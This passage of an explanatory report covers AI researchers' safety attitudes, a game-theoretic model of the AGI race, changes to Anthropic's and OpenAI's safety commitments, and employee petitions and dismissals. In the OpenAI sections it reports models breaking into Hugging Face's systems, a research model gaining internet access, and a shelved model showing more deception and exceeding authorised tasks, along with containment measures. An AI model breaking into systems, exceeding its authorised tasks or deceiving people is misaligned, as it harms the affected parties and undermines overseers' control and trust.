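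Zhang and colleagues then asked the opponents what they would do if their own organisation took up such work:

| Response to work on autonomous weapons | Share of opponents | Share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid working on the project | 75% | 55% |
| Raise concerns with a superior | 69% | 51% |
| Sign a petition | 61% | 45% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 42% | 31% |
| Speak out publicly | 34% | 25% |

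The often-quoted 31% therefore combines people who would leave with people who would only threaten to. It is also based on 306 answers, not 524. The figure falls to 11% for surveillance and 2% for logistics.

These promises to resign are a poor guide to how many people would give up a salary, because respondents were predicting what they would do in an imaginary situation. Moreover, 80% of them worked in academia, where many would never face it. Abdalla and colleagues found that computer science students who objected to military work often applied to companies that did it. Some researchers, however, had already acted on their objections, including about 3,000 Google employees who signed a petition against a Pentagon project in 2018.

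### What influential papers value, and what conferences can require

A researcher's career depends more on what colleagues cite and what conferences accept than on opinions about safety. Abeba Birhane and colleagues coded 100 influential machine-learning papers for the values they expressed, and Bo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the field favours technical and quantitative optimisation over effects on society. The choice of influential papers matters because frequent citation is one of the main ways researchers reward one another. A student who reads these papers to learn how to succeed will find that they are mostly about improving performance.

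Conferences can change this more directly, since an accepted paper at NeurIPS or ICML matters a great deal in AI. In psychology, journals helped reward careful methods by accepting studies before anyone knew the results. NeurIPS took a milder step in 2020. It required authors for the first time to submit a statement of their work's impact, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after advice from ethics reviewers, as Zhang and colleagues describe. The next year it replaced the separate statement with a checklist that also covers other research practices.

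Every author has to write an impact statement, so writing one doesn't put anyone at a disadvantage against rivals. But it's easy to write a few bland sentences about possible misuse, just as a psychologist can preregister a vague plan. Rejecting a paper has more force, because it denies the author the credit they hoped for. Four rejections are too few to show whether authors began to choose different projects.

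Researchers had already shown some support for such checks. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59% of respondents agreed that institutions should hold a serious discussion of ethics before publishing work that might do harm, and about a third disagreed. The proposed discussion would have to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to lead to a decision such as withholding part of the research.

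Such reviews conflict with the norm of sharing results, which Merton called communism, but AI researchers apply that norm more strictly to methods than to trained models. While 84% said that authors must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Earlier in 2019, OpenAI had applied this distinction to GPT-2, a text-generating system. It published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version for eight months, citing possible malicious use. Most researchers seemed willing to allow something like this, since describing the method satisfies much of the norm and withholding the model makes misuse harder. Withholding it also makes the results harder for others to check, and a company can use safety as an excuse for keeping a commercial secret.

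### Has safety work gained prestige?

Safety research has more approval than it did in 2016, and only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that it "often slows important progress and wastes time". But researchers can approve of safety work without admiring or hiring the people who do it.

Researchers' views on a specific problem give a better idea of what they admire. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's concern that a highly advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems, though important and difficult problems usually attract ambitious scientists. Some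 may have thought it premature or seen no promising way to begin. Field's respondents were also divided about timing, with 42% agreeing that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

Within safety and ethics, some kinds of work carry more prestige than others. Bo and colleagues asked about research that collects data directly from people, such as interviews with users or experiments on whether a chatbot manipulates them. Researchers in every discipline wanted to do more of this research than they did. Some technical researchers described it as messy or lacking in prestige, and it is also slow and expensive. One researcher estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people work with AI after losing a grant. A computer test can produce a paper in a few months, so a researcher who spends a year with patients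 or teachers risks falling behind.

Junior researchers described most vividly the pressure of valuing work that the people around them did not reward. One doctoral student's adviser wanted only to improve scores on standard tests and achieve AGI. The student planned to slip in the work that mattered to them "while on the surface making it still look like an AI research PhD". Another student, a woman in a theoretical group, avoided studies with human participants because she feared that colleagues would dismiss her as doing "'woman' research".

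Such stories may not be typical. Bo and colleagues interviewed only 17 people, most of whom already had some experience with human studies. In the wider survey, respondents rated harm to their careers as a minor obstacle, at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, below lack of time (2.6) and lack of funding (2.3). So there is stronger evidence that shortages of time and money push safety researchers towards computational work than that these researchers fear for their reputations.

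None of these surveys measures prestige directly. A better test would be to count how often prize juries and hiring committees choose people because of their safety work, particularly if the counts included departments and companies that don't specialise in it. Ringelberg's account of credit suggests watching whether researchers outside the specialty come to regard safety work as what a good AI researcher does. Generous funding could create many safety jobs without changing how those researchers regard the work.

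### Does concern about extinction crowd out present harms?

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI safety has put speculative, long-term dangers ahead of more immediate harms that fall more heavily on some groups. They want researchers and policymakers to concentrate on risks that already concern the public. Bo and colleagues describe the history behind this complaint. AI ethics gained momentum as deployed systems began to cause visible harm, while much of AI safety grew out of arguments about superhuman machines. Critics have linked AI safety to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. They say these ties made the field ideologically uniform and shut out other voices.

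Some evidence supports the claim that resources are uneven. One researcher in governance told Bo and colleagues that "the safety groups have money and presence", even at a conference meant to bring the two communities together. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on existential risk, helped pay for the surveys by Grace and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. This may help explain why researchers have been asked so many questions about extinction, though it doesn't make the surveys' findings wrong.

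The evidence that concern about existential risk has displaced other concerns is much weaker. If only 3% of AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry, it can hardly have displaced their other worries, whatever its effect on newspapers and governments. Grace and colleagues also gave half of their 2023 survey respondents an extra example of safety research, work to measure and reduce bias in AI systems. It made no significant difference to how much priority they wanted safety to have. If researchers had seen work on bias as a rival to safety research, including it should have changed some answers.

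Researchers from different disciplines in Bo and colleagues' survey also agreed on how serious several risks were. They rated both human extinction and biased decisions by AI as high risks, and considered biased decisions more imminent. They disagreed more about methods, and technical researchers collaborated across disciplines the least.

Money and attention are still limited, but to show that concern about extinction has harmed work on present problems, critics would need to establish what funders and journalists would otherwise have supported. Some donors might have paid for studies of bias, while others might have given nothing to AI at all. The two kinds of work also overlap, since a method for finding out why a system made a decision could help expose either discrimination or a dangerous goal. For a young researcher choosing a project, the more immediate competition to both may be work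 that improves performance, which is usually quicker to publish and easier for colleagues to admire.

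## AI companies' safety commitments under competition

Most AI researchers want more safety research, but frontier AI companies decide whether to delay a new model for it. Several of them have promised to hold back if their safeguards fall behind their models. These promises put a safety-first norm in writing, but they become harder to keep when a rival is about to release something better. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the best-known of these promises, which it had never had to act on. Later that year OpenAI twice stopped some of its training and shelved a model it had planned to release.

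### Why more competitors make the race riskier

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between companies to build AGI first, in which the harm could reach everyone. Hill and Stein's model of scientific races leaves out harm to people outside the race. In the AGI model, each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes an existential catastrophe. The winner expects an enormous reward. A catastrophe harms every company, including any that stayed out of the race, according to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work.

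Researchers find that when more companies split the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

An example with invented numbers, much simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. Each company either takes care or rushes. A company that rushes is twice as likely to win as a careful rival, but its AGI carries a 20% risk of doom instead of 5%. Winning without doom is worth 100, and doom costs every company 100. A careful winner can therefore expect 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90, and a winner that rushed can expect 60. A loser can expect −5 if the winner took care and −20 if it rushed. Before anyone knows who will win, the expected payoffs are these:

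| What the companies do | Two companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| All take care | 42.5 each | 14 each |
| One rushes and the rest take care | 38.3 for the one that rushes | 16.7 for the one that rushes |
| All rush | 20 each | −4 each |
| One takes care and the rest rush | 16.7 for the careful one | −7.8 for the careful one |

When two companies are racing to build AGI, neither gains by rushing as long as the other is careful, but when there are five, each does better by rushing no matter what the others do. A company's caution makes AGI safer only if that company wins, and it wins less often when it has more competitors.

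All five companies then end up at −4, so they would be better off if nobody built AGI. Yet a company that quit would expect −20, because the other four would still be rushing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same problem in their own model once the number of companies passes a critical level. Companies in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", Dziuda said in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

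### When a promise to go slower pays

Suppose two companies are both rushing and one makes a binding commitment to take care. If the rival believes it, the rival's best response is to take care too, which raises its expected payoff from 38.3 to 42.5. The company that made the commitment goes from 20 to 42.5. Among five companies, the same commitment would lower that company's expected payoff from −4 to −7.8, because the other four would keep rushing. A commitment to go slower therefore benefits the company that makes it only if rivals believe it and have a reason to slow down in response. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that such commitments help in some circumstances and can leave every competitor better off.

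An enforceable rule for every company may be enough even if no single company's promise is. In the example, such a rule would raise the payoff for each of the five companies from −4 to 14. Bueno de Mesquita therefore thinks companies may ask for regulation out of self-interest as well as public spirit.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer when there are few companies and more dangerous when there are many. A government that restricted computing power in a small market could therefore do harm. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a cautious public project, which could encourage private companies to slow down.

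These results follow from the assumptions, and nobody has tested them on data from AI companies. Some work serves both speed and safety, since customers also want a system that does what they ask. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents a theoretical model with more varied behaviour, in which companies may release products too early to gain an advantage but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. Early release becomes more likely as companies' technologies become more alike. The AI race is often compared to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, rejects that comparison in its title. The essay's invented example is a prisoner's dilemma with five companies but not with two.

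### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long had a reputation as the most safety-focused of the large AI companies. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) adapted the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It required stricter safeguards against theft and misuse for models with more dangerous abilities. Claude 2, the current model at the time, was at level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

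Anthropic's policy committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them. The company's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this commitment as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". Anthropic expected the level 3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". It also wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

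Anthropic's safety policy had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, note that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 the company widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Even so, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

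Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that language:

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards |
| Risks from rivals' models | No excuse for similar risks from Anthropic's | May be part of the case for going ahead, if the board and an independent trust approve |
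| Safeguards for much more capable models | Anthropic will define them in advance and meet them | Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone |
| Informing the public | A published summary of each major model's abilities and limits | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, and a list of public safety goals |

Anthropic kept every protection already in use. It promised to maintain its level 3 safeguards whatever its rivals did, and to make a serious effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduced at similar cost. The promises it gave up were about future models, for which safeguards would be hardest to build and the temptation to go ahead without them would be greatest.

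### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' objections

Anthropic mainly argued that one company's pause could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and those who had stopped would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) reported that its safety policy had led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and that the level 3 safeguards had proved affordable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its introduction. But the policy's danger thresholds were vague. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Slower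 laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and a single company could not meet the strictest security standards without their help.

The argument about careful developers is plausible, but it supports staying in the race carefully, not matching the fastest rival. In the invented example with four companies rushing, the total risk of doom is 20% whether the fifth company rushes or quits, but 18.3% if it stays and takes care. Anthropic's reasoning also favours its commercial interests, which is a good reason for outsiders to check how it applies the new rules.

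The original promise was also weaker than the kind of commitment that helps in the model, because Anthropic could always rewrite it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, makes this point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), though he grants that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Rivals had little reason to slow down in response to a promise that Anthropic's board could cancel. Eleven other companies eventually adopted similar frameworks, but that was much easier than joining a pause.

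Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but then warmed to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would break. They also point out that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger an expensive delay. Models can be dangerous before any public release, and the new risk reports cover some that only Anthropic's staff use.

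Williams and Freund still have serious objections. Breaking a clear promise to pause would have brought Anthropic public criticism and perhaps government action, but a report in which it admits high risk and justifies going ahead will attract less attention. Other companies may weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and its risk reports require outside review only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, and that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

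Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he blames AI companies for the race and argues that they should have pressed governments to turn their voluntary promises into law. Anthropic revised its policy four more times by 8 July 2026, according to the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes so quickly, but it makes any single version harder for rivals to rely on.

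Around the same time, Anthropic kept another commitment, which proved expensive, by refusing to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. But Anthropic's app then rose to the top of Apple's download charts. The limits on military use were specific, and the public could see at once whether the company was keeping them, whereas the promise to pause depended on thresholds that Anthropic itself found hard to apply.

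### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It also tightened the limits on what its research systems could reach and began rewriting its safety rules, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. The pause was to last two weeks, and early in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a major new model.

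OpenAI soon paused again, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI now trains these models without a live internet connection, has its strongest models continually test the barriers, and can use a central system to cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

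During the second pause, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

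OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review addresses a criticism from July, when outside reviewers urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff adopted a model widely. OpenAI says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

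Shelving a model is stronger evidence than publishing a policy, because OpenAI gave up a planned release. But the delays were short. The second pause lasted eleven days, and a replacement for the shelved model arrived about a month after the planned date. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be cautious, since customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and another break-in could have led to lawsuits or government restrictions. It would be stronger evidence if the company shelved a popular model over a safety problem that customers would never notice.

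OpenAI's leaders now argue for restraint across the industry. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI has said it will push for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect such appeals from a company that wants to slow down only if its rivals do.

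There are reasons to doubt how far the company will go. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. The US government may not want a slowdown either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same week, "We can't pause," arguing that China would not.

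### Counting safety staff and grading companies

A company's spending on safety should be harder to fake than its promises, but outsiders know little about it. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that everyone working on AI safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. She called this a rough estimate, and the total depends on whom one counts. An engineer who builds filters against weapons advice, for example, might belong to a safety team at one company and a product team at another. A headcount also leaves out how much computing power safety researchers get and whether they can delay a release.

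The broadest ratings come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table gives the results overall and for two of the areas. "Existential safety" covers companies' plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control.

| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
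|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their systems approached a danger threshold. It found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. It advised Anthropic to restore its pause commitment and advised OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's internal safety advisers.

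The Future of Life Institute's grades are a better guide to what companies disclose than to how safe they are. The institute relies mostly on public information, cannot check companies' claims independently, and acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture because it is hard to measure. The four companies that did not answer its questionnaire received the four lowest scores, but they may be careless or just secretive. The experts did not use fixed weights for the indicators, and each graded only some of the areas. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C since the previous edition may partly reflect two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

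The institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and several panel members share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, and another is whether it has answered the institute's questionnaire. A company can therefore lose marks partly for disagreeing with the institute or declining to deal with it. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt, because their customers add the safety controls.

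The panel saw no evidence from after 3 June, so the grades do not reflect OpenAI's pauses, its shelved model or its new reviews.

### Can incidents and scrutiny restore commitments?

Four leading companies retreated from promises to pause, and Anthropic named its competitors as the reason. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI say they could support a pause only if several well-funded companies, including some in the United States and China, stopped together on terms that each could verify.

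OpenAI's conduct since August suggests that an incident can restore some caution even while companies keep competing. It stopped training, cancelled a release and added reviews without waiting for a treaty or for its rivals. Pressure from outside the industry may have helped, as may pressure from within it, such as the July 2026 petition by AI company employees. However, OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October may make its staff less willing to object.

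Both readings can be right, because they concern different kinds of restraint. Competition seems to have weakened open-ended promises about future models, where it was unclear how far waiting would set a company back or how dangerous the models would be. Incidents led to short delays with a visible cause and a planned end, which set companies back much less. In 1974 biologists also found it easier to accept a pause that was narrow and had an end in sight.

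A company that becomes cautious only after an incident depends on that incident being mild enough to recover from. Boeing could redesign its software after the 737 MAX crashes, but an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to correct the mistake. Caution can also fade with public attention. OpenAI made its changes within the last few months, so no one yet knows whether it would keep them if a rival pulled far ahead.

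Companies would find commitments easier to keep if they could not cancel them alone. INPO inspected all the nuclear operators, but Anthropic says that no well-established organisations yet exist to review its risk reports. California, New York and the European Union have begun to fill part of this gap by requiring frontier AI companies to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Anthropic's original policy helped to inspire such laws, so a version of its promise to be open about risk now binds its competitors too, although a duty to publish a plan is much weaker than a duty to pause.

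## AI company employees who speak up

AI companies need skilled researchers and engineers to build their models. These employees are scarce, so they have some power to enforce a safety-first norm from inside, even though a company's board can rewrite its safety policy. Since 2018, they have petitioned their employers, resigned, spoken to the public and, in July 2026, appealed to the US government. They have won most easily when they asked for something specific that one company could do alone.

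### Google's petition and the OpenAI resignations

In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. In 2018 employees petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and about a dozen resigned over it. That June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

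The petition concerned a single contract, small by Google's standards, which the company could drop without falling behind in its main business. But the victory was temporary, because the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons work from its principles. It has since signed a new Pentagon deal. A former Google DeepMind researcher tried to stop that deal by sending Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, a 25-page proposal for contract limits and oversight. He testifies in Stan (2026), *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, that Google signed before its policy staff had finished considering it.

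The 2024 dispute at OpenAI was about resources. The company had pledged a fifth of its existing computing power to a team working on how to keep control of AI far more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) lists Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders among the other safety-focused staff who left around then. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He added that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

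That month the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from ever disparaging the company. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their equity, a share in the company's value that they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and told former employees that it would not enforce them.

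In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them did so anonymously. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They wanted companies to:

- stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks
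- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts
- support open criticism
- refrain from punishing people who went public after other channels had failed.

OpenAI backed down on its exit contracts, which required little sacrifice once they had become an embarrassment. The resignations seem to have done less to slow the race. By July 2026 Leike and Saunders were both working for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Staff pressure on one company might not be enough. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, wrote that companies struggle to make credible commitments and verify one another's safety, which gives them more reason to cut corners (Fortune, 2024). He thought regulation could help.

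### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it, so society may need "the option to buy time".

The statement asks the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to slow down now or say what the tools would be or when governments should use them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said many of the signatories did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

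One version of the statement has 1,171 signatures. The total rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it.

### Who signed

The most detailed record is a copy of the first day's list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved. Of its 1,134 signatories, 867 gave a name and 267 (24%) stayed anonymous. The last column below comes from a rough calculation by Andrew Trask, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. His calculation uses slightly later counts and staff numbers from LinkedIn.

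| Employer | Signatures | Share of signatures | Rough share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% (of Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Not calculated |
| Others | 18 | 2% | Not calculated |

So at least nine in ten employees at each of the first three companies had not signed by then. Some may have disagreed with the statement, and others may not have heard of it or may have disliked signing things in public.

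Many senior people signed. The first 20 names on the list include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of its other co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, also signed. Further down, the list includes recruiters, salespeople, a network engineer and many of the researchers who train the models.

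The list cannot show whether junior or senior staff were more likely to sign. It gives no ages, many signatories left out their job titles, and "Member of Technical Staff", the most common title at Anthropic and OpenAI, can cover almost any rank. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers focused on prominent people, which would make the signatories look more senior than the staff as a whole.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, which makes fear of employers a weaker explanation than it first seems for why a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous. Some may have signed before they knew about the endorsements, and others may have wanted to avoid strangers' attention. Colleagues can still learn from an anonymous signature that one more person shares their concern. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that people in different companies and countries can coordinate once they see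 that the others also want to slow down.

### Why they asked the government

The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A petition to Anthropic would at best have slowed only Anthropic, leaving it at the disadvantage that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe in their model.

Companies may also have trouble agreeing on such a rule by themselves. Competitors that jointly limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law, a problem that signatories at both Google and OpenAI raised. Each company would also need a way to check that the others had slowed, and companies in China would have to take part. Governments can negotiate with each other, inspect companies and compel unwilling ones to comply. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, still wanted companies to start designing such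 arrangements before the government got involved.

The wording also let people with different views sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI could do more harm than good if governments did it carelessly, so he wanted them to plan it before a crisis. Sawyer and many others probably would not have signed a demand for an immediate halt.

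This broad support required a weaker statement. *Pacing the Frontier* committed its signatories to nothing about their own work, whereas the biologists who signed the 1974 letter deferred their own experiments. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, called the statement progress but said it was "softpedaling". He wrote that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

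Another doubt is whether officials in Washington will listen. One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on managers, and that physicists' letters against nuclear weapons had little success. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that credible public statements make it politically safer for officials to act. The petition may therefore be most useful if an incident makes officials look for a plan.

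### Support from two companies and opposition from Zuckerberg

Anthropic said it supported the petition, and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the company had helped shape the petition's language.

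Unlike the Maven petitioners, the OpenAI and Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their employers. That made signing safer, but it also makes their signatures weaker evidence that staff will stand up to management.

Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement, but the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued the opposing view on the day it appeared. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, should not be "restricted to a few institutions", as Semafor reports. He said wide access would protect against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). In August he called one entity having too much control the biggest risk from AI. He also said that Meta's independent board would be able to approve the safety criteria for new models and review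 whether releases met them (Axios' *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

Zuckerberg's argument overlaps with the common charge that leading companies want rules because rules keep competitors out. Some signatories shared this worry. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement a bit "conflicted" because he firmly opposes regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to suit themselves. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI into a few hands, and that a mechanism invented during a crisis would probably be a bad one.

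Whether the leaders would gain depends on the rule. A limit on the most advanced systems would bind the leaders first and give others time to catch up. An expensive licence for every developer would hurt small companies most, and a ban on publishing models for others to adapt would hurt companies whose business depends on publishing them. The petition doesn't specify which of these rules to adopt, so the charge is a reason to examine any detailed proposal rather than to reject the request. Zuckerberg has a commercial interest too, since a company that wants to overtake its rivals has little to gain from a limit on how fast it can develop AI.

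### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Wang had coined the term "pacing". Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI had allowed METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

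A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, and each gave a short account on social media. OpenAI replied with a public statement and released an internal memo. The table sets out both sides, based on the letter, NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

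| Point | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | The stated reasons were a pretext | All three broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once |
| Korbak's contact with METR | OpenAI told him orally that this was the reason, with no details. Talking to METR was his job | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator, and OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR |
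| Balesni's contact with other safety groups | Senior leaders knew about and supported the work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them | No details given |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | She had it for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | No details given |
| A leak to the press about models that are harder to monitor | None of them was the source | No details given |
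| Effect on other employees | Colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders | "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" |

The two sides disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI says its policies are clear, but Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still developing policies for such investigations while this one was under way. Dated copies of the rules would settle much of this disagreement. Outsiders also don't know what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, who received it, or whether colleagues who behaved similarly kept their jobs. Neither side has published the evidence, and METR declined to comment.

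A company can have good reasons for strict rules on information. Details of a break-in could help attackers, and an executive's email may contain other people's secrets. The company may also be unable to discuss former employees in public, but it could still give those employees written reasons, which Korbak says he never received.

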